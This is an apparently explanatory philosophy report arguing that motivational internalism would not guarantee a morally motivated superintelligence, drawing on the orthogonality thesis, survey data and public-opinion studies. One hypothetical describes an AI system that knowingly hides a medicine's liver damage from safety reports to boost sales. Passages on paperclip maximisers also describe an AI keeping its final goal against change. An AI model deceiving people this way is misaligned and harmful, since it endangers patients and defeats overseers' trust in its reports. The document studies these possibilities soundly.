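# Why the truth of motivational internalism would not guarantee morally motivated AI

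## What do motivational internalism and the orthogonality thesis say?

Motivational internalism is the view in moral philosophy that a person who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily moved, to some degree, to do it. Externalists hold that someone can make the same judgment and not be moved at all. Philosophers have mostly had humans in mind, but some people argue that a superintelligent AI would know what is right and so, if internalism is true, would also be moved to do it. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012, is in tension with that conclusion. It is the claim that high intelligence could be combined with more or less any goal.

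Suppose Anna says, without joking, that it would be wrong to lie to her friend, and she can explain why. Then she lies and feels no reluctance, not even a faint one outweighed by a stronger desire. An externalist can accept that she thinks the lie is wrong and doesn't care. An internalist would conclude that, if she really has no reluctance, she never sincerely judged the lie to be wrong. Perhaps she was reporting what other people think, or perhaps she has never properly understood the word "wrong".

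### Strong internalism

Internalism comes in several strengths, and the version that matters most here allows no exceptions. Let J be a moral judgment: a sincere first-person verdict that one morally ought, or ought not, to do something. Let M be moral motivation: being moved, to some degree, to act as morality requires (or, if the verdict is mistaken, as the person thinks it requires). Strong internalism is the following claim.

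> Necessarily, whoever makes a moral judgment (J) is moved to some degree to act on it (M).

Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, call this "simple internalism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) uses "strong internalism" differently, for the view that a moral judgment motivates without the help of any separate desire. In this report, "strong" means only that there are no exceptions.

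Internalists claim that moral judgments necessarily motivate, which is a stronger claim than that they always do. Externalists could accept that every human being who ever lived felt some motivation from every moral judgment they made, and attribute this to human nature. Internalists hold that there could not be a person who makes a moral judgment and feels no motivation. Most of them think this follows from the concept of a moral judgment, much as being unmarried follows from the concept of a bachelor. A single possible counterexample would refute so strong a claim, as Faraci and McPherson (2017) point out in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation* about the parallel thesis for judgments of what one ought to do in general.

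"Sincerely judges" refers to a state of mind, so saying the words isn't enough. A convicted criminal who wants a lighter sentence may tell the court he knows what he did was wrong and mean only that other people call it wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare described this as using a moral word in an "inverted commas" sense. The judgment must also be about oneself, so strong internalism, as stated, doesn't cover what a person feels when she judges that somebody else ought to keep a promise.

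Strong internalism says only that a moral judgment moves a person to some degree, so other desires can outweigh the moral motive. It is compatible with a woman judging that she ought to give to famine relief, feeling some pull towards giving, and keeping the money because she wants a holiday more. On the philosopher J. L. Mackie's reading, Plato thought that knowledge of the good would overrule every contrary inclination. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers reject, apparently without exception, the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides other motives. The pull may even be too weak for the person to notice. Strong internalism is therefore hard to refute by watching what people do, and it is also little help in predicting what they will do.

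Many internalists think the strong version goes too far, because a severely depressed person seems able to judge that she ought to do something and yet feel no motivation to do it. They restrict the claim to people who are rational or psychologically normal. From here on, "internalism" means the strong version, because it offers the most to anyone who hopes that a machine's moral judgments would bring good motives with them. If the strong version gives no guarantee, the weaker ones give none either. Philosophers do defend the strong version; Bromwich, for example, defends it without exceptions in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* (2013).

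### The case for internalism and the case against it

The main reason to be an internalist is that moral opinion seems practical by nature. Bromwich imagines a friend who can't decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, you persuade him that he morally ought to. He agrees, then says that now the question is settled, he is going home to bed. When you remind him about voting, he answers that he knows he ought to vote but doesn't see why that gives him any motive to do it. Most of us would be baffled, but we wouldn't be if you had persuaded him only that the polling station was in the library. Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, describes the thought behind such examples as being that there would seem to be no point in making moral judgments if morality weren't practical in this way.

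The philosopher Michael Smith argues for internalism by considering what happens when people change their moral views. Suppose Jones believes that abortion is wrong and joins the protests outside a clinic, until Thomson convinces her that it is permissible. Everyone would expect Jones to stop protesting. Internalists can explain this because they think the new judgment brings a new motivation with it. Smith thinks externalists can explain it only by attributing to Jones a standing desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He calls this desire a fetish. He says a good person cares directly about her friends and about justice, not merely about them as instances of rightness.

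Externalists have answered that someone can want to be moral and also care about her friends for their own sake. Faraci and McPherson describe overlapping ordinary motives, such as kindness, prudence and the wish to be able to justify oneself, which would make most people's motivation follow their moral judgments fairly closely even if the connection were not a necessary one. Smith's argument therefore seems to fall short of a proof, because human nature could produce the same reliable connection that internalism would lead us to expect.

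The main reason to be an externalist is that amoralists seem possible. An amoralist is a person who speaks and reasons competently about morality but is unmoved by it. This description contains no obvious contradiction, and some real people come close to fitting it, at least in part of their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who works for the sick and poor for twenty years because she judges that she ought to. Then she decides she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to do the work but is no longer motivated to do it, though she is neither depressed nor apathetic. Faraci and McPherson say that every vegan philosopher has met people who announce that they are convinced they ought to be vegan but are just not motivated to do it. An internalist can always reply that such people still have a trace of motivation too faint to notice. This reply is consistent,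 but the only reason to believe that the trace exists in every such case is that internalism requires it.

Philosophers have also looked for amoralists among clinical patients. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, are a counterexample to internalism. They reason about moral questions at a normal level and reach normal verdicts, yet they often fail to act on them, and they lack the change in skin conductance that other people show when they see emotionally charged material. Roskies took the missing skin response as evidence that the patients lacked moral motivation. Some critics doubt that the patients have moral beliefs, and others think that they do have the motivation. Shaun Nichols instead asked laypeople about psychopaths. Björklund and colleagues report that a majority thought a psychopath can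 understand moral requirements without being motivated to meet them. If internalism is a claim about our ordinary concept of moral judgment, that result counts against it, though people may not all have the same concept.

The amoralist clearly has predictive moral knowledge (K), which is the ability to say accurately what is right or wrong, or what people will judge to be so, whether or not it moves the knower. Externalists take K as evidence that the amoralist understands what she says, and so makes real moral judgments. Bromwich disputes this step from K to J with an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Albert can identify sofas as reliably as anyone, but he has a theory that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that most of them would collapse if anybody sat on them. He applies the word correctly without understanding the concept. Bromwich argues that a person might likewise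 sort right acts from wrong ones without understanding the verdicts she gives. The example removes one reason for thinking that amoralists refute internalism. It can't show that understanding a moral verdict requires motivation, and Bromwich doesn't use it for that.

Philosophers are almost evenly split between internalism and externalism about moral motivation. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on a hundred questions. Of the 1,429 who responded to the question about moral motivation, 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, 39 percent accepted or leaned towards externalism, and 12 percent were undecided, according to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* results. An argument about AI that needs either view as a premise therefore relies on a claim that a large share of philosophers, both specialists and non-specialists, reject.

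Motivational internalism is distinct from moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives a weaker definition of realism, on which moral claims purport to report facts and some of them are true; some accounts add that these facts are independent of human thought. Realism concerns whether there is anything for a moral judgment to get right, while internalism concerns the link between a person's moral judgment and her motivation, whether or not the judgment is correct. Smith accepts both views, while David Brink is a realist and an externalist. Other philosophers use internalism to argue against realism. They reason that if moral judgments always motivate, and beliefs by themselves never do, then moral judgments aren't beliefs, and there is nothing for them to be true of.

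### Intelligence, final goals and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out which actions will bring about a given result). Intelligence in this sense does not require wisdom or sensible aims. Bostrom illustrates this with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. This may make him irrational, but he could still be superb at planning and so very intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

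A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Most people want money for what it buys, so money is not a final goal for them, but freedom from pain may well be. Bostrom's examples of final goals for machines are intentionally odd, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as possible. The orthogonality thesis is his claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it could have. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles". On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, nearly every point would represent a possible agent. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

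Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* (2025) illustrates the appeal of the thesis with a thought experiment. Aliens arrive and credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. We would compare plans by how many paperclips each would yield, and we would grow food and do research in the meantime, because engineers need to eat to keep making paperclips. None of this reasoning depends on why we want the paperclips. So there could be an agent that reasons in the same way and wants them for their own sake.

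The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, not a forecast. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not follow that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal would be practically easy. Yudkowsky states the thesis as the claim that the space of possible designs contains at least one agent with a given goal. This does not settle which designs engineers will build or which goals their methods tend to produce. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a stronger form, on which such an agent need be no more complicated or inefficient than its goal requires, but that too is a claim about designs, not about how likely anyone is to build them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who warn about AI for sliding from the claim that an unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that it is likely.

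*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts the possibility but rejects the forecast. It grants that a highly intelligent paperclip maker is possible, but disputes that such a goal would survive training, self-modification and competition, which it predicts would favour agents that value intelligence itself. Even if that prediction is right, it would not guarantee human morality. Bostrom's formulation of the orthogonality thesis makes only the weaker claim about possibility, which is enough to block any inference from a machine's intelligence alone to its good intentions.

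Intelligence as Bostrom defines it includes skill at prediction, so it covers much of K, such as the ability to predict what people will call right or wrong. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could excel at this and still have making paperclips as its only final goal. Yudkowsky describes a machine that forecasts with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about goodness but is not compelled by any of it. Such an AI, which has K but not M, is an unmoved system. An externalist may say that it makes moral judgments and ignores them, while a strong internalist has to say that it makes no moral judgments.

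## How is internalism used to argue that a superintelligence would be moral?

An unmoved system would know what is right but have no inclination to do it. Some people have suggested that a superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds humans in nearly every field of thought, could not be like this. Their argument combines internalism with moral realism and with claims about what such a mind would know. In full, it runs as follows.

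1. There are moral truths, including truths about what a superintelligence ought to do.
2. It is possible to know these truths.
3. If it is possible to know them, a superintelligence would come to know them.
4. Whoever knows that she morally ought to do something judges that she ought to do it.
5. Necessarily, whoever makes such a judgment is moved to some degree to act on it.
6. So a superintelligence would be moved, to some degree, to do what it morally ought to do.

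Premise 1 combines moral realism with the claim that some moral truths are about what the machine ought to do. The second part is needed because a moral judgment (J) is a verdict about what one ought to do oneself. If morality made demands only on humans, a superintelligence could know all of it and never conclude that it ought to do anything. Premise 2 rules out moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths even if there are some. The reason to believe premise 3 is that a superintelligence would be better than we are at finding things out, and it would be odd if ethics were the one subject it could not learn. Premise 4 seems obvious, because philosophers generally hold that knowing something includes believing it. Premise 5 is strong internalism.

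The argument is valid (its conclusion must be true if its premises are) as long as "knows" has the same meaning in premises 3 and 4. Premises 1 to 3 imply that the superintelligence knows what it ought to do. By premise 4 it also judges that it ought to do it, and by premise 5 that judgment moves it. Premise 3 is plausible because we expect a superintelligence to excel at moral questions as it would at any others, but that is an expectation about predictive moral knowledge (K). Premise 4 is obvious only for knowledge that includes a sincere first-person verdict. Anyone who uses the first meaning in premise 3 and the second in premise 4 hasn't shown that the machine judges anything, so the step from knowing to judging needs a separate defence.

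The conclusion that a superintelligence would be morally motivated also doesn't show that it would act morally, which is what people usually want from the argument. The woman who feels some pull towards famine relief but spends the money on a holiday is moved to act morally and doesn't do so. The argument would need a further premise, which internalism doesn't supply, that the superintelligence's moral motives would be strong enough to outweigh whatever else it wanted.

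### Versions of the argument

The combination of realism, knowability and internalism comes from the mathematician Häggström (2019), who doubts that it holds. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, he looked for weaknesses in this framework, which he regarded as the only one available for predicting the goals of advanced AI. The framework joins Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. He considered four possible problems with it, including moral realism, and judged the criticisms far from conclusive.

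Häggström (2021) returns to the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, a reply to the philosophers Müller and Cannon. They had pointed out that a superintelligence would by definition surpass humans at ethical reasoning as well as at planning, and thought it would surely then realize that killing everyone for a trivial goal was wrong. Häggström asks what "wrong" would mean to a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. Suppose it means breaking the Ten Commandments. The machine could easily work out that killing all humans would break them, but it has no evident reason to care about them. He thinks the most promising way around this difficulty is to suppose that some morality is objectively true.

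Häggström adds that realism isn't enough. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to learn the true morality, and knowing it must compel the agent to act accordingly. He calls the three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He labels the second "moral cognitivism", though philosophers normally use that term for the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. His "moral internalism" is also unusual, and much stronger than strong internalism. It goes directly from knowledge to action, so it covers premises 4 and 5 as well as the missing premise about the strength of moral motives. The woman who knows that she ought to give to famine relief but keeps her money would be a counterexample to Häggström's internalism, though not to strong internalism.

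If the Tall Order were true, it would undermine one of the usual reasons for thinking that a machine would keep whatever final goal it started with. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips would judge any change of goal by how many paperclips would result, and by that standard it should nearly always keep the goal it has. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine which switched for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible, while the Tall Order implies that a sufficiently intelligent agent cannot have them.

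Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with a middle position between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. If a machine's final goal can change over time until it settles, the orthogonality thesis implies that it could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order implies that it could settle only on the one morality prescribes. There may instead be several goals it could settle on, some much better for us than others. Häggström's argument would then be wrong, but so would the idea that more or less any goal can survive in a highly intelligent mind.

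Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives a more careful version, in which internalism is a claim about motivation and doesn't guarantee action. He notes that some philosophers instead define internalism as the claim that whoever judges that she ought to do something has a reason to do it. That definition would be less useful here, since an agent can have a reason and be indifferent to it. Dung also considers the weaker, conditional forms of internalism. If premise 5 used one of these, the argument would need another premise, that the superintelligence meets the condition, and there is no reason to expect a machine to be psychologically normal by human standards. Dung therefore grants his opponents the strong version, but argues that it doesn't help them because it only determines which agents count as making moral judgments.

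An earlier version of the argument is based on beliefs instead of knowledge. Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, calls it the "motivating-belief objection" to the orthogonality thesis. On this objection, the more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs. An agent with accurate moral beliefs will be motivated to act on them. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to act as accurate moral beliefs require. Since such beliefs forbid some goals, greater intelligence makes it more likely that an agent can't have those goals.

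Danaher's version concludes only that superintelligences would tend to be moral, which is easier to defend than the claim that every superintelligence would be. Realism is implicit in it, since moral beliefs can be accurate only if there is something for them to be accurate about. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, Danaher (2014) adds realism explicitly and says that it makes the objection particularly powerful. Neither version includes a step from knowing to judging, because the agent has moral beliefs from the start. Both include a step from being motivated to acting, but neither has a premise about how strong the motivation is. Danaher thinks that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they probably motivate very strongly.

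Danaher thinks the argument's weak point is the claim that accurate moral beliefs motivate. Followers of David Hume deny this claim because they think beliefs never motivate without a separate desire. Bostrom mentions this view but doesn't rely on it. He replies instead that some other desire might override the moral belief, that a system might be intelligent without having the belief, or that someone might build a highly intelligent system with nothing resembling beliefs or desires. Danaher complains that this last reply is little more than a restatement of the orthogonality thesis.

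Danaher came to take more seriously the suggestion that a highly intelligent machine might lack the moral beliefs. In 2012 he thought that skill at means-end reasoning would have to include the capacity to form accurate beliefs. By 2014 he allowed that an agent might get what it wants without having true beliefs about everything. He compares this with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours survival, and so needn't produce minds that track the truth. A paperclip maker would need accurate beliefs about steel and about what humans would do if they discovered its plans, but it's harder to see why it would need any belief about whether it ought to make paperclips. Danaher also points out that a very intelligent agent might be drawn towards nihilism, the view that there are no moral truths, although he doesn't argue that nihilism is true. He concludes that we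 should proceed as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because the philosophy is so uncertain and the stakes may be high.

Some people expect intelligence to bring good goals without relying on internalism. A 2023 forum essay, *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, starts from Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The essayist argues that if this man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is and start to care about pain on Tuesdays. Similarly, the essayist argues, a machine millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would change its goal. The essayist gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50 percent chance of being true and puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8 percent.

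This argument depends on what a fully rational agent would pursue, whereas strong internalism applies to anyone who makes a moral judgment, however irrational. The essayist says that most humans suffer from akrasia, or weakness of will, and so can fail to do what they see they have most reason to do, but that a fully rational AI would not. The essayist can therefore accept that an intelligent psychopath makes moral judgments without being moved by them, and attribute this to a failure of rationality. An internalist who allows no exceptions would have to say that the psychopath either feels some moral motivation or makes no moral judgment.

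The essay therefore needs its own premise that a superintelligence would be rational in this demanding sense. It gives three reasons. An AI able to take over the world would be generally intelligent, not just good at a few tasks, so it would be strange if it could discover mathematical truths but not moral ones. Evolution shaped humans for breeding, yet we acquired a general ability to reason that lets us see what is wrong with ignoring Tuesdays. And GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, could discuss morality as coherently as other subjects. These are mainly reasons to expect a superintelligence to have moral knowledge. GPT-4's coherence is evidence of K, which a system unmoved by morality would also have. The essay gets from moral knowledge to a change of goal by claiming that it is irrational to see that something is worth pursuing and not pursue it. Bostrom could accept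 this claim and still deny that intelligence, as he defines it, makes an agent rational in that way.

The essayist puts the chance that moral realism is true at about 85 percent, then offers a wager that we lose nothing by assuming realism is true, because nothing matters if it is false. The essayist gives this wager a 50 percent chance of being sound, adds half of the remaining 15 percent, and concludes that realism has a 92.5 percent chance of being true. But 92.5 percent is the chance that either realism is true or the wager is sound. The 85 percent figure is the relevant one for predicting what a machine would do, because a good reason to act as if there were moral truths wouldn't create any for the machine to discover.

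### How many philosophers accept the premises?

Dung describes the premises as reasonably popular. He cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 65.35 percent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88 percent anti-realism. On moral motivation, 41.18 percent favoured internalism and 44.80 percent externalism. Respondents could endorse more than one answer to each question.

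The results for philosophers in general are similar. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62.07 percent of the 1,719 who answered the question about realism favoured it. This total and the earlier ones for internalism and externalism cover respondents of every specialism, so they neither confirm nor contradict Dung's figures for metaethicists. If both sets of figures are right, internalism is slightly ahead among philosophers at large and slightly behind among the specialists. It has also lost ground. In a comparison limited to similar departments, PhilPapers found that support for internalism fell from 34.9 percent in 2009 to 29.6 percent in 2020, while support for externalism rose from 29.8 to 33.2 percent. (These shares are lower partly because they count philosophers who skipped the question or were unfamiliar with the issue.)

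The argument needs both realism and internalism to be true, and we can't work out from the separate percentages how many metaethicists accept both. On Dung's figures, the share could be as low as about 7 percent or as high as 41 percent. It would be about 27 percent if opinions on the two questions were unrelated. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely to be externalists, which would put the share below 27 percent. He cites no correlation for this, but there is good reason to expect one. Realists usually think that moral judgments are beliefs. In the 2009 survey, the correlation between realism and that view was 0.562, the highest in PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*. Anyone who holds that view and also agrees with Hume that beliefs alone can't motivate will find it hard to accept that moral judgments necessarily motivate.

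Even the number who accept both views would overstate support for the argument. The survey question didn't separate the strong version of internalism from the weaker ones, so many of the internalists presumably hold a weaker one. The survey also had no questions about moral scepticism, though Dung says that it plays only a minor role in current debates, or about whether a machine with K would make moral judgments.

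### The public's expectations

People who have never heard of internalism also tend to expect an intelligent machine to have good motives. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies, four of them pilots, with 3,895 participants in total. All nine were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. In the five main studies, British participants read about a fictional AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In some versions, the agent had very high or very low intelligence. In others, its intelligence started very low and then rose greatly because of an advance in machine learning or, in Tom's case, a pill.

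One of the pilots illustrated the AI's intelligence with a breakthrough in vaccine research, which might have made the AI seem kind as well as intelligent. Myers and Everett used more neutral descriptions after that. In the last three studies, they also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's definition. They then asked separately about moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong) and moral motivation (wanting to help, avoid harm and be fair). These correspond roughly to K and M, respectively.

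Participants inferred both competence and motivation from intelligence. In a study of 353 people, those who read about a highly intelligent agent rated it higher on both than those who read about an unintelligent one. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the description accounts for, leaving aside the experiment's other factors, was 0.50 for competence and 0.16 for motivation. In a second study, 362 people rated the same agent before and after it became more intelligent. Ratings of moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom.

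In the final study, 365 people directly rated how the gain in intelligence would change the agent, on a scale from drastically reduced to drastically increased. They expected the AI's moral motivation and moral competence to increase, with average ratings 0.92 and 1.25 standard deviations above "remain the same", respectively. The ratings for Tom were almost identical. Participants also expected the more intelligent AI to be more trustworthy and more dangerous.

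So people infer M from intelligence, even just after being told that "intelligence" means only skill at achieving goals. The studies don't show whether participants thought of the machine as making moral judgments, so we can't tell whether anything like internalism influenced their answers. Participants may have been generalizing from people they know, since they drew much the same inference about Tom. The contrast with a very unintelligent machine may also have enlarged the effect, if participants doubted that such a machine could care about anything.

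The inference could be popular and still be wrong. Myers and Everett say the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public believes. They accept that more capable AI systems now tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions, but attribute this largely to developers' safety training. So someone who expects a machine to behave well because it is intelligent might be roughly right about the systems companies sell today but badly wrong about an equally capable system without safety training.

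## Why does internalism settle how a state is classified and not how a system behaves?

The argument from internalism works only if a superintelligence makes moral judgments, and predictive moral knowledge (K) doesn't show that it makes any. Bostrom addressed a version of this problem in 2012. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and that anyone who fully comprehends them is necessarily motivated to act on them. He replied that the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because an agent could plan flawlessly and yet lack some other faculty needed to comprehend the moral facts fully.

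Suppose a drug company puts an AI system in charge of selling a new medicine and writing its safety reports, and the system's only final goal is to sell as much of the medicine as possible. A trial shows that the medicine sometimes damages the liver. The system correctly predicts that nearly everyone would condemn hiding this, and it can explain why: patients ought to know the risks, and some of them will die. It also works out that a warning would halve sales and that nobody is likely to notice an omission, so it leaves the liver damage out of the report.

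The system in this story need not make a planning error or a mistaken forecast. It takes people's condemnation into account as a shipping company takes storms into account, as a possible obstacle to its plans. If Bostrom's supposition is right, the system hasn't fully comprehended the moral facts, since they would otherwise have motivated it, but the patients are no safer for that. Bostrom concentrates on planning ability because he wants to know what different kinds of system would do, and he warns that a system could fall well short of full rationality and still be very powerful. He doesn't show that a system would in practice have this planning ability without full moral comprehension, and people who think that intelligence brings moral sensitivity would deny that it would.

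### What strong internalism rules out

Dung thinks that people who expect internalism to make a superintelligence good have mistaken it for an empirical hypothesis about the effects of moral judgments. On his view, it is a conceptual claim about what must be true for us to be justified in saying that someone makes a moral judgment. He imagines a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitation, turns all humans into paperclips. Strong internalism is compatible with this. It implies that the superintelligence wasn't making a sincere moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting."

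The logic is simple. Strong internalism is the claim that, necessarily, if there is a moral judgment (J), there is moral motivation (M). Any claim of the form "if J, then M" is equivalent to its contrapositive:

> If not M, then not J.

The original wording leads us to expect a motive wherever there is a moral judgment. It is equivalent to its contrapositive, which lets us infer from a missing motive that there was no judgment. Neither version implies that the judgment ever occurs.

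Strong internalism rules out only making a moral judgment without being moved by it. The drug system isn't moved, so a strong internalist must deny that it sincerely judged that it ought not to hide the damage. She can still accept every detail of the story, including the forecast, the explanation and the false report.

Internalism settles only how a state is classified, even though it says that moral judgment is necessarily connected to motivation. Similarly, it is necessarily true that every widow has had a spouse who died, but this doesn't tell anyone whether a particular woman is a widow, and it has no effect on her husband's health. Internalists disagree about whether motivation is part of a moral judgment or, as the philosopher Jon Tresan holds, only has to accompany it, but both groups accept that a state without motivation is not a moral judgment.

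A strong internalist and an externalist would describe the drug system as follows.

| Question | Strong internalist | Externalist |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system know that people would condemn hiding the liver damage? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it morally motivated? | No | No |
| Does it judge that it ought not to hide the damage? | No, because it is unmoved | Perhaps, if it understands what it says about the matter |
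| What will it do if a trial reveals another side effect? | Hide it if that would sell more | Hide it if that would sell more |
| What would lead it to issue a warning? | A change that made warnings better for sales | A change that made warnings better for sales |

The internalist and the externalist disagree only about whether the system makes a moral judgment. The externalist need not say that it does, since she might think that machines can't make judgments at all or that this one doesn't understand its own words. Both predict the system's behaviour from its goal and its forecasts, so neither has any reason to expect it to be more honest next time.

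Bromwich discusses a human parallel from the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir. Virginia asks Patrick to help a politically persecuted stranger, which he could do without any apparent risk. Patrick readily agrees that he has a moral obligation to help, but says he can't be bothered, and he later shows no sign of regret. An externalist can say that he sincerely judges that he ought to help and is unmoved. An internalist has to say either that the judgment isn't sincere or that Patrick has some motivation to help but a contrary inclination outweighs it. Svavarsdóttir thinks the externalist's explanation seems reasonable, so internalists need an argument for ruling it out. Bromwich answers with Patrick's twin sister Patricia, who agrees that she ought to help and then does. Bromwich says that in her case externalists are the ones who rule out a reasonable explanation, that her judgment was bound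 to motivate her. Patrick doesn't help on either account, so Virginia would be unwise to rely on him whichever side has the burden of proof.

An optimist about AI needs a different conditional, "if K, then M". Häggström's stronger version of internalism, on which any sufficiently intelligent agent who knows the true morality must act on it, comes closer to this. If that principle covered predictive knowledge, it would imply that the drug system can't exist as described. But deriving "if K, then M" from strong internalism requires the further premise "if K, then J", and internalism doesn't settle whether a mind could have K without J.

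### How can an internalist deny that the system judges?

If a system can discuss medical ethics as well as most doctors, denying that it makes moral judgments may look like a trick to save internalism. Internalists have faced the same complaint about human amoralists. Bromwich's answer begins with the example of Albert, whose odd theory of sofas shows that someone can apply a word correctly without understanding it.

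Bromwich admits that Albert is disposed to say strange things about sofas, whereas an amoralist may say only sensible things about morality. The amoralist seems to lack only a disposition to act, and the same is true of the drug system. Internalists therefore need to explain why lacking that disposition would show that the amoralist isn't making a moral judgment. The externalist Russ Shafer-Landau expects them to answer by defining a moral judgment as one that motivates, which would assume what is in dispute.

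Bromwich replies that internalists can appeal to independent theories of what moral judgments are. Some internalists think a moral judgment is an attitude that motivates by its nature, as disapproval might, rather than a belief. On this theory, someone completely indifferent to the hiding of side effects doesn't disapprove of it, so she doesn't judge it wrong, whatever she tells people. Other internalists think that moral judgments are beliefs, and that some beliefs can motivate without a separate desire. They can treat a complete lack of motivation as evidence that the belief is missing. Neither theory gives us reason to think that an accurate forecaster of moral opinion must have the attitude or the belief.

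Michael Smith's comparison with colour, which Bromwich also describes, suggests how even a superintelligence could lack a concept as ordinary as "wrong". Smith imagines a woman, blind from birth, who has a reliable method for using colour words. Many theorists would deny that she has mastered colour concepts, because they think mastery partly consists in being able to have the right visual experiences. Even if she were a brilliant physicist, learning more about optics wouldn't let her see red. Similarly, Dung says that internalists give different accounts of why amoralists fail to make moral judgments, but that in each account the reason concerns the judgment's motivational role and doesn't depend on the amoralist's intelligence.

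The blind physicist might be able to invent an operation that gave her sight, and a superintelligence might be able to redesign itself so that moral considerations motivated it. But the physicist presumably wants to see, whereas the drug system's only goal is sales. A conscience would reduce sales whenever a trial went badly, so the system would normally keep its goal, for the same reason the paperclip maker would.

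Another of Bromwich's examples comes from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Eugenie is well brought up and morally sensitive until a group of libertines corrupts her. Afterwards she still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but she is now repelled by what she calls good and attracted to what she calls wicked. Bromwich notes that many philosophers find it hard to believe that anyone could be so evil. If Eugenie is possible, a strong internalist has to say either that she no longer makes moral judgments, even though she gives the same verdicts as before, or that some trace of her old motivation survives.

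The drug system's engineers could make the reverse change by replacing its final goal with the welfare of patients and leaving its forecasts as they were. The system would then start to report side effects, and an internalist might start to say that it makes moral judgments. The new goal would explain the honest reports, and the internalist's new description would also depend on that goal. Persuading the company that internalism is true would not have made the reports honest.

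Milevski, in *The challenge of amoralism*, defends strong internalism with an argument about evidence. Suppose a friend convinces Michael that he should stop eating animal products, but Michael adds that the evidence gives him no motivation to do so. This is as puzzling as the man who agrees that he ought to vote and goes home to bed. Milevski argues that evidence good enough to warrant Michael's assent must either give him some motivation or force him to admit that he doesn't really assent. Externalists will say that this principle assumes internalism, though Milevski denies it. Even if the principle is true, the drug system can satisfy it by not assenting, because it could produce the sentence "hiding this would be wrong" as a prediction of what a good doctor would write.

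Externalists reject these defences of internalism, and they may be right. If an accurate and articulate amoralist does make moral judgments, the defences fail and strong internalism is false. If the defences succeed, accurate and articulate moral talk isn't enough for moral judgment. The optimist needs strong internalism to be true and a machine's moral talk to be enough for moral judgment, but the amoralist case shows that she can't simply assume both.

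### Can someone be sure that a system judges but doubt that it is moved?

Probabilities make the disagreement easier to see. In the story, we know the drug system's final goal, but nobody would be certain of a real system's goal. Suppose an observer is 90 percent sure that a real system makes moral judgments, because it answers moral questions so well, and 30 percent sure that it has any moral motivation, because of what she knows about its training and conduct. Can she also be certain of strong internalism?

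She can't. Imagine 100 equally likely possibilities. The system judges in 90 of them and is moved in 30. Even if it judges in all 30 of the possibilities in which it is moved, there are 60 left in which it judges and isn't moved. Strong internalism implies that there are none. In general, anyone who is certain of strong internalism must be at least as confident of M as she is of J:

> P(J) ≤ P(M)

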